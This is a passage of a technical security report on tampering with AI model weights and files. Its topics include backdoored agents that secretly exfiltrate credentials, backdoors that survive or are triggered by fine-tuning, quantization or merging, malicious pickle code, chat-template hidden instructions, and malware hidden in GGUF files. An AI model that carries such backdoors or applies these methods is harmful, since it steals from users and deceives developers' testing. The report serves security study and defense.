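Leakage of fine-tuning data affects the downstream developer. Feng and Tramèr showed in 2024, as Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, note, that an attacker can corrupt a pretrained model so that it captures the data on which others later fine-tune it. A single neuron shows how weights can hold such data. Suppose it computes *w* · *x* + *b* for a training example *x*. One ordinary training step changes the weights by

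Δ*w* = −*η* *g* *x* and Δ*b* = −*η* *g*

where *η* is the size of the step and *g* measures how the neuron's output affects the loss. Dividing Δ*w* by Δ*b* gives *x*, so anyone who can compare the neuron's weights before and after the step can recover the example. Normally, thousands of steps on different examples blur together and this doesn't work. A tamperer would have to prepare the base model so that some examples stay separate.

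### Agents with a covert action in their weights

Tampering can do more direct harm when the model is an agent that can run commands. In October 2026, Haryati and Zychlinski, of the security company JFrog, published a demonstration based on Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They trained an adapter for about three hours on one Apple computer. When the resulting model has a tool for running commands, it starts each conversation by reading a secret, such as a password for another service, and sending it to the attacker, then answers the user's question normally.

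The trigger is the presence of the tool, so the attacker doesn't need to get a special phrase into the conversation. Someone who tests the model only as a chatbot will see nothing unusual, because the model doesn't attempt the theft without the tool.

Haryati and Zychlinski tested nine setups in each of five tool-calling formats, and the model behaved as they expected in all 45 cases. They expected it to send the secret in only 25 of those cases. In another 15, they expected the attempt to fail quietly because something was missing, and in the remaining five there was no tool. In a format absent from its training, the model attempted the theft in only two of nine setups.

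The model ran the covert command in all 20 trials where its instructions prohibited such commands. A firewall that allowed only lookups of internet addresses did not stop the theft either, because the model hid the secret in the lookups. The secret got out in five of six formats. Allowing lookups only for approved addresses blocked the theft.

The altered model completed all 12 ordinary chat and coding tasks, and the original completed 11. Twelve tasks are too few to rule out a small loss of quality, but a user would probably not notice one. All the secrets were fake, and the tests covered only one model and six opening messages, so other models and conversations might give different results.

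An attacker can also choose a narrower trigger. Haryati and Zychlinski describe SilentCall, a 2026 project whose agents start leaking credentials once the computer's date reaches a chosen year. The agents leaked credentials in at least 99.6% of requests after that date, but a test run before it would not detect this.

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, plant covert actions by reprogramming neurons that are normally inactive. In one example, the trigger is the name of a particular company's code repository in the user's request, and in another it is a message showing that the agent has connected to a live database. With triggers like these, an attacker could publish one altered model for everyone and have it misbehave only for a chosen victim.

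## Which weight changes survive fine-tuning, quantization and merging

An attacker who publishes an altered model can't control whether other people fine-tune it on their own data, quantize it, merge it with other models or train a new model on its answers. A planted behavior often survives these steps, and a short calculation shows one reason.

### Why clean training can leave a backdoor alone

Take a layer that multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*. For each training example, let *g* be the vector that measures how the loss changes with each of the layer's outputs. The gradient for *W* is then *gx*ᵀ, a matrix that contains every entry of *g* times every entry of *x*. One training step of size *η* on several clean inputs changes the matrix by

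Δ*W* = −*η* Σ *gᵢxᵢ*ᵀ

so the layer's response to a trigger vector *k* changes by

Δ*W* *k* = −*η* Σ *gᵢ*(*xᵢ* · *k*)

If *k* is orthogonal to every clean input, each *xᵢ* · *k* is zero, so the sum is zero at every training step. The response to the trigger therefore stays the same however long training lasts.

In the earlier example of a calculated edit, the altered matrix had rows (0, 0) and (2, 1), and it turned the trigger (1, 0) into the planted output (0, 2). Suppose all clean inputs reach the layer as (0, 1). If *g* = (*a*, *b*), then *gx*ᵀ has rows (0, *a*) and (0, *b*), so training changes only the second column of the matrix. The layer's response to the trigger depends only on the first column, so the trigger would still produce (0, 2) however much the developer retrained the layer's response to (0, 1).

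Real training differs from this in several ways. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the data. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.001%, then 10,000 steps reduce the planted output from (0, 2) to about (0, 1.81). Some optimizers, such as Adam, rescale the update for each weight separately, which can disturb the response to a trigger spread over many columns.

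Clean inputs may also overlap with the trigger. For example, training on (0.1, 1) changes the response to the trigger about a tenth as much as it changes the response to that input. The calculation also covers only one layer. If training changes the earlier layers, the trigger may arrive as (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0), which would change the output to (0, 1.5). If it changes the later layers, (0, 2) may no longer lead to the attacker's answer.

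The size of *g* also matters. When a model already answers the clean examples well, *g* is close to zero and training changes little, even where inputs overlap with the trigger. Fine-tuning on familiar data should therefore damage a backdoor less than fine-tuning on a new task.

### From one future category to any task

In 2019, *Regula Sub-rosa* introduced the latent backdoor, which an attacker plants in a base model for a category that the model doesn't yet have. The attacker might target a politician whom a government office will probably add to its face-recognition system later. The method has four steps:

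1. Temporarily retrain the base model to recognize the target.
2. Compute a trigger, a small square in the corner of the image, that makes the representation of any image at a chosen layer resemble the target's.
3. Adjust the weights to bring those representations closer together.
4. Put back the original final layer, so that the published model has no output for the target.

The backdoor does nothing until a developer adds the target as a category and trains the new final layer on clean photographs. That layer learns to connect the target's representation with its name, and the trigger produces the same representation.

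With at most 50 images of the target, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% on traffic signs, faces and irises. With a single image, the average success rate ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces. The face model was 91.8% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 97.4% for one built on the genuine base model. An attacker who isn't sure whom to target can plant several backdoors at once, but the success rate fell to 60% in a test with nine politicians.

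Latent backdoors depend on frozen layers. Researchers planted one at layer 14 of a 16-layer face model, and its success rate dropped to zero when the developer retrained any earlier layer. However, the attacker can use the model's instructions to recommend which layers to freeze. A developer with little data has good reason to follow them, since retraining more layers on the same data lowered the face model's accuracy.

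In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) removed the need to guess a future category. They worked with BERT, a language model that developers often fine-tune into a text classifier. BERT adds a special marker to the start of each text, and the classifier usually uses only the model's output for that marker. Shen and colleagues trained BERT to output a fixed vector for the marker, such as all 1s, whenever a trigger word appeared. For ordinary text, they kept its outputs close to those of an unaltered copy.

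Any classifier built on this model gives every text containing the trigger the same label, because it receives the same vector each time. The attacker doesn't know in advance which label that will be, but can reach more labels by planting several triggers with different vectors. On average, eight triggers covered 95% of the labels in a news task with four categories and 68% in a task with nine.

Shen and colleagues measured success by how many times they had to insert the trigger before the label changed. After full fine-tuning on 8,000 product reviews, rare words such as "serendipity" took an average of 2.4 insertions. Most triggers kept working until the developer used about 128,000 reviews, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. Repeating the same data up to 25 times weakened the attack much less than adding reviews did. Most of the classification datasets they found on Hugging Face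 had fewer than 100,000 examples.

Whether fine-tuning erased a trigger also depended on the word chosen. When the task was to judge whether reviews were positive, the model largely forgot the triggers "great" and "bad", which took 8.4 and 14.8 insertions. The trigger "the" took only 1.72, although it appeared 40,124 times in the fine-tuning data, so appearing often in clean data isn't enough to erase a trigger. Fine-tuning probably changes how the model responds to words such as "bad" because they help show whether a review is positive, which "the" does not. The pattern is rough, since "disappointed" also indicates sentiment but took only 2.58 insertions.

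### Conflicting results on full fine-tuning

Recent experiments on language models had quite different results. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents to send private information to an attacker's server whenever a trigger appeared in what they read, then fine-tuned the agents on clean data. On τ-Bench, which tests customer-service tasks, the attack success rate stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. On WebArena, which tests web browsing, it stayed at 100%, even though the clean data came from the same collection the researchers had earlier poisoned.

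Boisvert and colleagues poisoned an unusually large share of the training examples for these backdoors, 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena. In another experiment, 100 poisoned examples, or 2.5% of the data, were enough for a 97% success rate. A backdoor trained on thousands of poisoned examples may last longer than one trained on only a few, and the tests with clean examples don't show how long a backdoor trained on fewer would last.

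A lighter backdoor, with 5% poisoning, survived reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and gets a reward for completing them. Three passes through 200 clean tasks raised the model's task success from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so no reward depended on how the model responded to it.

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *MetaBackdoor*. Their backdoor makes a model reveal its system prompt, the private instructions a developer gives it, when the input is long enough. They planted the backdoor with data from programming tasks. Fine-tuning the model to sort news articles by topic then reduced the attack success rate to about 40%. The finished model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, almost the same as one built on a clean base model, so its accuracy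 did not reveal the backdoor.

The choice of trigger probably explains part of the difference. The agent experiments used specific text that clean data would not contain. Wen and colleagues' trigger was length, so any sufficiently long article contains it and comes with a correct answer that contradicts the backdoor. In a separate test, they increased the number of such contradictory examples in the poisoned training data from 20 to 100. The success rate fell from 97% to 78% for a backdoor that required an exact length, and from 98% to 95% for one that worked at any length above a threshold.

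The leak also used a threshold, so overlap may not fully explain the fall to 40%. But unlike the news data, the mixed training data still contained poisoned examples that reinforced the backdoor.

The new tasks also differed. The agents were still learning to call tools, so the malicious action fitted the kind of output they were being trained to give. The model in *MetaBackdoor* was learning to answer with a topic, which conflicts with reciting its instructions. The two teams also used different models and amounts of data. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

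### The case that fine-tuning is enough

*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers can remove backdoors from image classifiers simply by training all the layers on clean data. Its strongest evidence concerns encoders. A backdoor in one trained on CIFAR-10 worked 99.8% of the time on a downstream task when the developer trained only the classifier on top, but only 12.7% of the time after one pass of full fine-tuning. The task had ten categories, so random guessing would give about 10%.

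The attacks were less effective when the base model was itself a classifier. For a model trained on 100 categories of photographs and then fine-tuned on ten others, the success rate of a BadNets attack fell from 94.5% to 22.1% after 100 passes. But when the developer kept the original task and fine-tuned on a clean version of its training data, one attack still worked 97.8% of the time after 100 passes.

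We would expect this from the gradient calculation, because the model already does well on its own task, so *g* is small and clean training has little to correct. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tested four attacks and found that fine-tuning on clean data left most backdoors working, with BadNets the exception. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, cites an analysis in which ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed the size of the weights.

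To remove backdoors that survived ordinary fine-tuning, Sha and colleagues raised the learning rate. A rate of 0.1, a hundred times their usual rate, removed backdoors within one pass but lowered accuracy. They then alternated between high and low rates, a method they call super-fine-tuning. This cut the success rate of the attack that had survived 100 ordinary passes to about 8% and kept accuracy high.

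The method needs enough clean data. With only 10% of the training set, the same attack still worked 95.4% of the time on CIFAR-10. Raising the peak rate from 0.1 to 0.3 generally solved this, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.9% to 88.1%.

Their claim therefore holds for many image backdoors under suitable training, but not for fine-tuning in general. Developers adapting a large language model usually choose a low learning rate to preserve the model's existing capabilities. The attackers in these tests also hadn't prepared for such training; the encoder attack, for example, was designed for developers who freeze the encoder.

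Attackers can design backdoors to survive fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) presents P-Trojan, a language-model backdoor designed to survive several rounds of training on new tasks. Its success rate after fine-tuning was two to four times that of the attacks it was compared with. Training methods that preserve a model's performance on earlier tasks also helped preserve the backdoor. For example, mixing in old examples helps preserve useful skills but also limits how far the weights move.

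### Backdoors that wait for fine-tuning

An attacker can also make the developer's own training activate the backdoor. Tests of the published model then don't detect it, because the behavior isn't there yet.

*Watch your steps* (2025) describes such an attack on language models, called FAB. Before publishing the model, the attacker repeatedly simulates a user's fine-tuning and adjusts the starting weights so that the malicious behavior appears afterwards. The attacker also trains the model to answer much like the original until the user fine-tunes it, and adds noise during training to help the attack work under different fine-tuning settings. The attack needs no trigger phrase, and the behavior can emerge after fine-tuning on almost any dataset.

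The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tests of FAB covered only models with up to 3 billion weights. FAB's success rate dropped sharply when the user's task conflicted with the planted behavior. The same may have happened with the system-prompt leak.

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on image models. The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of a model on data like the victim's and computes a trigger that works on all of them. The attacker then trains the base model on the expected task and the backdoor together. Before releasing the model, the attacker trains it once more to suppress its response to the trigger.

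One test used satellite images in 45 categories, and the attacker wanted the model to answer "parking lot". The attack succeeded 0.01% of the time before the victim fine-tuned the model and 87% of the time afterwards, when accuracy on ordinary images was about 93%. The low rate before fine-tuning is not very surprising, because the published model could not yet do the task and classified only about 2% of ordinary satellite images correctly, roughly what guessing would give. Still, a developer who tests the model at that stage gets no warning.

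Older methods did poorly in the same test. After full fine-tuning, the latent backdoor reached 2% and FAB, adapted to images, reached 22%. Jin and colleagues attribute much of their own method's success to teaching the model the expected task during poisoning. In their experiments, models that had learned the task better kept more of the backdoor. A possible reason, based on the gradient calculation, is that fine-tuning changes a model less when it has already learned the task.

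The attacker must anticipate the victim's task. The attack carried over to a different collection of satellite images, where it changed 87% of eligible predictions to "parking lot". But when the victim fine-tuned a model of house-number photographs on handwritten digits, its success rate fell from 45% to 0.04%, even though both tasks use the same ten labels.

Training only an adapter can still activate such a dormant backdoor. In the one test with LoRA, the attack succeeded 55% of the time after the victim updated 2.54% of the weights.

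### Backdoors that wait for quantization

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarser scale. Suppose a layer multiplies each of 100 inputs, all equal to 1, by a weight of 0.26 and adds the results to get 26. Rounding the weights to the nearest 0.1 changes each one to 0.3 and the total to 30. Normally, some weights round up and others round down, so the errors largely cancel, but an attacker can choose weights whose errors add up to a particular change in behavior.

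One way is to train a malicious model and find the range of full-precision values that rounds to each of its quantized weights. The attacker then retrains the model to behave well, keeping every weight within its range. The published file passes tests at full precision, but quantizing it brings back the malicious model.

*AGENTQ* (2026) demonstrates this on an agent. Researchers loaded the same file in a 16-bit format and in NF4, a common 4-bit format, and asked the agent for a simple investment calculation ten times in each. The agent made the correct tool call every time, but it also made a malicious call in all ten NF4 runs and in none of the 16-bit runs. The test was small and used only one request, but the contrast is clear. The malicious call used a tool that the benchmark's example tasks did not offer, so a test based on those examples could have missed it.

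According to *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), such a backdoor would work in practice only if people test the model at full precision and quantize it only afterwards, the malicious output looks like an ordinary limitation of the model, and the attacker understands the quantization method. The last condition isn't very restrictive, because most people use one of a few standard tools. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites attacks that work with three widely used methods, GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF. *Mind the Gap* (2025) presents an attack on GGUF and assumes that the attacker controls both the training data and the training procedure.

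A repackager who quantizes a popular upload for home computers could activate the backdoor without knowing it. They might notice if they tested the finished 4-bit copy instead of relying on tests of the original.

An ordinary backdoor can also survive quantization without special preparation. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) compared a normal backdoor with a quantization-activated one in an image classifier. The normal backdoor worked 94.9% of the time at 32 bits, and both worked more than 90% of the time at 8 bits. Small rounding errors have little effect on a strong response to a trigger, just as they have little effect on accuracy.

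### Merged models and shared adapters

A common way to merge models is to start from their shared base model and add a fraction of each fine-tuned model's changes:

merged weights = base weights + *λ*₁Δ₁ + *λ*₂Δ₂ + …

Here Δ₁ is the difference between the first fine-tuned model and the base, and *λ*₁ is the fraction of that difference to add. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) explains that if one of these differences contains a backdoor, a scaled-down copy of the backdoor enters the merged model.

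In the two-by-two example, the original layer turned the trigger into (1, 0) and the altered one turned it into (0, 2). If the merge uses half of the altered model's changes and the other models don't change the response to the trigger, the result is (0.5, 1), which may not be enough to produce the attacker's answer. An attacker who expects this dilution can plant a stronger response. If the uploaded model turns the trigger into (−1, 4), the merged model will turn it into (0, 2).

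The attacker doesn't need to know which other models the victim will merge. In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), the attacker fine-tunes the base model twice, once on clean data and once on a poisoned version of the same data. Subtracting one set of weights from the other leaves mostly the backdoor, which the attacker can use to build a malicious model to upload. The data can come from different tasks than the ones the merged models were trained on.

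People combine adapters in a similar way. *LoRATK* (2024) tested a backdoor in an adapter that improves a language model's mathematics. The backdoor inserted the attacker's chosen content 90% of the time, which fell to 80% after the adapter was merged with a clean one for programming. The merged adapter scored 0.305 on math problems, compared with 0.314 when both adapters were clean, so a user would be unlikely to notice the difference.

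An adapter can also add a backdoor to an unaltered base model. Checking the base model's weights would not reveal the backdoor, because the tampering is in a separate, much smaller file.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. The student doesn't copy the teacher's weights, so the orthogonality argument doesn't apply. It can learn a backdoor only through the teacher's outputs, and if the trigger never appears in the prompts, those outputs may contain little or no sign of the backdoor.

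*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) tested whether several existing backdoors in language models survive distillation. When the trigger was present, the teachers showed the malicious behavior about 20% of the time, compared with less than 6% for students trained on the teachers' answers to clean prompts. The teachers' low rate makes this a fairly easy test for distillation to pass. The researchers also built a backdoor specifically to survive distillation, and it did transfer to students. Distillation therefore removes many ordinary backdoors, but a developer can't rely on it against an attacker who has planned for it.

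The outcome is very different if triggers get into the training examples. Boisvert and colleagues hid malicious instructions in web pages and tool outputs that an unaltered teacher agent read while collecting examples. The instructions affected 5% of the examples for τ-Bench and 2.3% for WebArena. Students trained on these examples obeyed the same instructions 100% of the time on τ-Bench and 92% on WebArena, up from 17% and 41%. In this report's terms, this is data poisoning, not weight tampering, but the student's developer ends up with much the same problem.

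### What tends to persist

The table shows the evidence for each kind of reuse. The percentages are attack success rates. They can't be used to rank the operations by safety because the experiments used different models, tasks and triggers.

| Operation | What tends to persist | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training only the final layers | Backdoors tied to the output of a frozen layer | 96.6–100% on four image tasks (*Regula Sub-rosa*) |
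| Full fine-tuning | Varies with the trigger, the new task and the training | Above 90% and 100% for agents (Boisvert and colleagues); about 40% for a system-prompt leak (Wen and colleagues); 12.7% for an image encoder (Sha and colleagues) |
| Fine-tuning with high learning rates | Few of the image backdoors tested, given enough clean data | About 8% for an attack that survived ordinary fine-tuning (Sha and colleagues) |
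| Reinforcement learning on clean tasks | The one agent backdoor tested | 99.7% before, 99.6% after (Boisvert and colleagues) |
| Fine-tuning a model with a dormant backdoor | The backdoor becomes active if the attacker anticipated the task | 0.01% before, 87% after; 55% in a LoRA test on another task (Jin and colleagues) |
| Quantization | Ordinary backdoors at 8 bits; specially prepared ones become active | Above 90% at 8 bits (*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*); malicious calls in 0 of 10 runs at 16 bits and 10 of 10 in NF4 (*AGENTQ*) |
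| Merging adapters | A somewhat weakened backdoor | 90% before, 80% after (*LoRATK*) |
| Distillation on clean prompts | Little of an ordinary backdoor, but some purpose-built ones | About 20% in teachers, below 6% in students (*Pay Attention to the Triggers*) |

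## Code, templates and hidden data in model files

An attacker can tamper with a model's files without changing how its weights behave. The program that loads a model reads the configuration file to determine what kind of model to build, fetches any code the repository supplies for it, and fills in the stored weights. A language model also needs its tokenizer and chat template, and the program runs the template for every prompt.

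At several of these points, the files can do more than supply numbers. The weights file may run code as the program reads it, the repository may contain harmful code, and the template may add text to the prompt. A model file can also carry data that the model never uses.

### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and the machine-learning library PyTorch has long relied on it. A pickle file consists of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Some of these instructions call a Python function, specified by name, with stored values. To restore weights, they call functions that PyTorch provides, but an attacker can specify a different function, such as one that runs system commands.

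That function runs while the file is loading, before the user has a model to inspect. The remaining instructions can then rebuild a working model, so the user may notice nothing. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, a malicious pickle can give an attacker full control of the user's computer.

PyTorch's loading function has a setting called weights_only, which allows only the functions and data types needed to restore weights. PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025, turned it on by default, so an ordinary load now stops with an error if the file calls anything else. The change doesn't protect people who use older versions or who turn the setting off to load a file that needs other functions.

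Hugging Face designed another format, safetensors, to avoid the problem. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the type, shape and position of each tensor (a block of numbers, such as a weight matrix), and the numbers follow. The file contains no instructions for the loading program to run.

### Code that comes with the model

Some models have a design that the user's software doesn't include, so their repositories supply Python code for it. Hugging Face's libraries run this code only if the user sets the trust_remote_code option. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face require this option. The paper also cites a survey that found automatically executed code in over 45,000 repositories on five platforms, none of which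 isolates the code from the rest of the user's system.

Model code that a user approves can do harm long after the model has loaded, because it runs at every step of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues wrote model code that finds secrets in the training data, such as passwords for online services, and makes the model memorize them. The attacker can later extract them by querying the finished service. On a 3-billion-weight Llama model fine-tuned with LoRA, the attack recovered the exact secrets more than 98% of the time. It works even if the training computer has no internet connection.

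In 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws that let a repository run code even when the user had not allowed it. The flaws affected two Hugging Face libraries, transformers (its main library for language models) and diffusers (for generating images, video and audio).

| Flaw | Affected versions | How the code got past the safeguard | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with the optional kernels package | The configuration file could change an internal setting | 5.3.0 (March 4) |
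| CVE-2026-5241 | transformers 5.2.0, for LightGlue models | The configuration file overrode the user's choice | No fix listed |
| CVE-2026-44827 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | The library ran a file that its check had missed | 0.38.0 (April 30) |
| CVE-2026-45804 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | The repository could change after the check | 0.38.0 (April 30) |
| CVE-2026-44513 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | The check covered the wrong files or never ran | 0.38.0 (April 30) |

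Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, explains the first flaw. The transformers library copied fields from the configuration file into the model's internal settings, including private settings that outsiders were not meant to control. One of these settings specified the code for a central part of the model's calculations, and it could point to any repository on the hub. The library then downloaded and ran that repository's code without a warning.

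According to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, the exposure lasted about six months, starting in August 2025. Users downloaded vulnerable versions about 232 million times, according to Underhill, but only installations with the kernels package were at risk. Version 5.3.0 asks for consent before it loads untrusted code of this kind. Upgrading doesn't remove a malicious setting from files already on disk, so Pluto Security also advised users to search their stored configuration files for it, SecurityBrief UK reports.

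In the second, simpler flaw, the configuration file of a LightGlue model could set its own value for trust_remote_code, and the library used that value instead of the user's when it loaded a nested part of the model. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) lists only version 5.2.0 as affected.

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes the single design mistake behind all the diffusers flaws. The library looked for custom code in one step and loaded the files in a later one, so an attacker only had to make the second step load code that the first had missed. In one case, the loader turned a missing setting into a file name and ran any file with that name. In others, listed in GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), the library checked one repository and took the code from another, or skipped the check because the user was loading the model from a local folder.

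To exploit CVE-2026-45804, an attacker who controlled the repository had to add malicious code in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the check and the main download. This would rarely work against a particular person, but it could catch someone if the model were popular. If 100,000 people a day downloaded the model for the first time, spread evenly over the day, that would be about 1.16 people per second, so each attempt would catch 1.16 × 0.3 ≈ 0.35 people on average. An attacker who repeatedly made and reversed the change would catch about one person for every three attempts.

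Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani also reported a related flaw in transformers that affects people who do allow remote code. The library can fetch and run a newer version of the code than the one the user read and approved, though it shows a warning. Users can avoid this by specifying an exact version of the repository.

### Chat templates

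The chat template that arranges a conversation for the model is a small program. It is usually written in Jinja, a language that supports conditions and loops, so it can treat some messages differently from others. Legitimate features such as tool calls need this ability. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) described how an attacker could use it to plant hidden instructions, and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works.

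Let *T*(*m*) be the prompt that the original template makes from a conversation *m*. The tampered template, *T′*, works as follows:

*T′*(*m*) = hidden instruction + *T*(*m*) if the user's latest message contains the trigger

*T′*(*m*) = *T*(*m*) otherwise

The hidden instruction appears as system text, ahead of any instructions from the service's operator. The user doesn't see it, and the model can't distinguish it from genuine system text. Without the trigger, the original and altered templates produce identical prompts, so this backdoor has no effect on ordinary inputs, whereas a backdoor in the weights can slightly reduce accuracy on them. The change adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds.

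Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families. In one experiment, the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers, and the trigger was "please answer precisely". Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original template and with the tampered one, both with and without the trigger. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no trigger, and 14.8% with the tampered template and the trigger. The trigger or the tampered template alone made little difference.

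In a second experiment, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address in the model's answer. On average, the models did so about 90% of the time when the address had to be visible, 81% when it had to be hidden in a comment and 67% when it had to be encoded.

Larger models were often easier to misuse. With the trigger, accuracy fell to 19.2% for the smallest Llama model and 0.2% for the largest, and the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families showed the same pattern. This is probably because larger models follow instructions better, though Fogel and colleagues say they have not established this. Qwen3-4B was the most resistant, with an accuracy of 67.6% when the trigger was present.

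All 18 models in the paper ran on llama.cpp, an inference engine (a program that runs models). Only three also ran on Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, although the abstract says that the results hold across 18 models and four engines. For those three, attack success differed by less than 5% on average between engines. This is unsurprising, because each engine applies the template before the text reaches the model. The other 15 models would probably behave similarly, provided the operator uses the template that came with the file.

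The attack's results against agents were more mixed. On AgentDojo, a test of whether attackers can divert an agent from its task, the attack succeeded 69% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. One of AgentDojo's defenses marks text from outside sources so that the model won't treat it as instructions. This defense made no measurable difference, because the hidden instruction arrives in the prompt itself.

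Fogel and colleagues also attacked two working agents. A web-browsing agent sent fake card details to the researchers' server in all four runs, then completed the purchase as normal. A coding agent added a link to an attacker's script in all five runs after the developer asked it to make an application "production ready". According to the setup notes for the browsing test, the server loads the tampered template from a separate file. The test therefore shows what such a template can do, but not that the copy inside the downloaded model file would have the same effect.

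In the question-answering tests, the researchers added the trigger themselves, so we know how models respond to the hidden instruction but not how often real users would type the phrase. The browsing agent is more worrying because its trigger was the wording of an ordinary checkout form, which the agent would see on any purchase.

An older flaw in llama-cpp-python, CVE-2024-34359, allowed a template to run code on the user's computer because the library didn't isolate templates from the rest of the system. The library's developers fixed it in 2024. Isolation doesn't prevent the newer attack, because adding text to a prompt is something templates normally do.

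### Unread bytes and spare precision

Most quantized models on Hugging Face use the GGUF format, which packs the weights, tokenizer settings and chat template into one file. A table near the start of the file records where each tensor begins. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts of the file that this table points to. Someone can add an entire program after the last tensor, and the model will load and behave as before.

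The added bytes do nothing by themselves, so the attacker needs a way to extract and run them. A tampered template can help by making the model output a request for the user to run a command, as attackers did on Hugging Face in 2026.

Attackers can also hide data in a model's weights. Düzgün traces this idea to *EvilModel* (2021), which hid malware in the weights' low-order bits, the ones that affect their values least. For example, changing the last eight bits of a 32-bit weight of 0.5 can raise it to at most about 0.500015. Using eight bits per weight, an attacker could hide 100 megabytes in a model with 100 million weights and hardly affect its answers.

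Strictly speaking, this is weight tampering because it changes the stored parameters, but its purpose is to carry data, not to alter the model's behavior. As with bytes at the end of a file, another program has to extract the hidden data.

### How the formats compare

| | Pickle | Safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the weights file | Runs during loading unless the program restricts it | None | None |
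| Python code in the repository | Can run if the user allows it | Can run if the user allows it | Not used by llama.cpp and similar programs |
| Chat template | In a companion file | In a companion file | Inside the model file |
| Extra bytes at the end of the file | Usually ignored | Refused | Ignored |
| Data in low-order bits | Possible | Possible | Possible, with less room at low precision |

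Safetensors did not always refuse files with extra bytes. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, audited the library and found that a safetensors file would still load after someone appended a second file to it. They built files that were valid in two model formats at once, so two programs could load different models from the same file, and someone might test one model and deploy the other.

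Hugging Face fixed this by requiring the header to account for every byte of data. Suppose the header lists one tensor at bytes 0 to 400 and another at bytes 400 to 1,000. If the data section contains 1,050 bytes, the last 50 belong to no tensor and the library refuses the file. Gaps between tensors are not allowed either, according to the format's documentation on Docs.rs.

The rule doesn't prevent all hidden data. The header can hold free-form text, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* gives its maximum size as 100 megabytes, which is more than enough for a small program. The library also doesn't check the values of the weights, and doing so couldn't detect tampering, because backdoors and data hidden in low-order bits both consist of ordinary numbers.

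Safetensors also does not protect the chat template, the configuration file or any Python code that comes with the model. These are in separate files, which the safetensors library never opens. Someone who chooses a safetensors model to avoid malicious code may still download all three from the same repository. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes an attack through templates stored with the tokenizer, so the danger from templates is not limited to GGUF.

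### What survives when others reuse the files

A person who downloads a repository and uploads it again unchanged passes on everything in it. Conversion, quantization and fine-tuning normally load the model and write new files, so what survives depends on what the software reads and which parts it copies. The table is based mainly on how the formats work, since researchers have done few direct tests.

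| Tampering | Conversion to another format | Quantization | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a pickle | Normally lost, but can run first | Normally lost, but can run first | Normally lost, but can run first |
| Python code in the repository | Kept if the new copy still needs it | Kept if the new copy still needs it | Usually kept |
| Chat template | Usually copied | Usually copied | Usually copied |
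| Bytes after the last tensor | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Data in low-order bits | Kept if the precision stays the same | Lost | Lost where the weights change |

Developers are likely to keep the template that came with a model, because models are trained on a particular arrangement of text and Fogel and colleagues note that the wrong one degrades their answers. In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates, or about 575 files per template. This suggests that most people copy a template rather than write their own, though it doesn't show that tampered templates spread.

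As with altered weights, how far the attack spreads depends on which copy the attacker changes. People usually make GGUF files from the developer's original release, so a changed template in that release could end up in every GGUF file later made from it.

Data after the last tensor is much easier to remove. Düzgün published a tool that rebuilds a GGUF file without the extra bytes and leaves the weights unchanged. Any program that reads the tensors and writes them to a new file should also drop the extra bytes, even if its user doesn't suspect they are there.

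Data hidden in the low-order bits of a model's weights survives a change of format if the new file stores exactly the same numbers. Storing 32-bit weights at 16-bit precision discards it, because the shorter numbers have no room for those bits. Fine-tuning scrambles it only in the layers that the developer retrains. Training a separate adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so all the hidden data survives.

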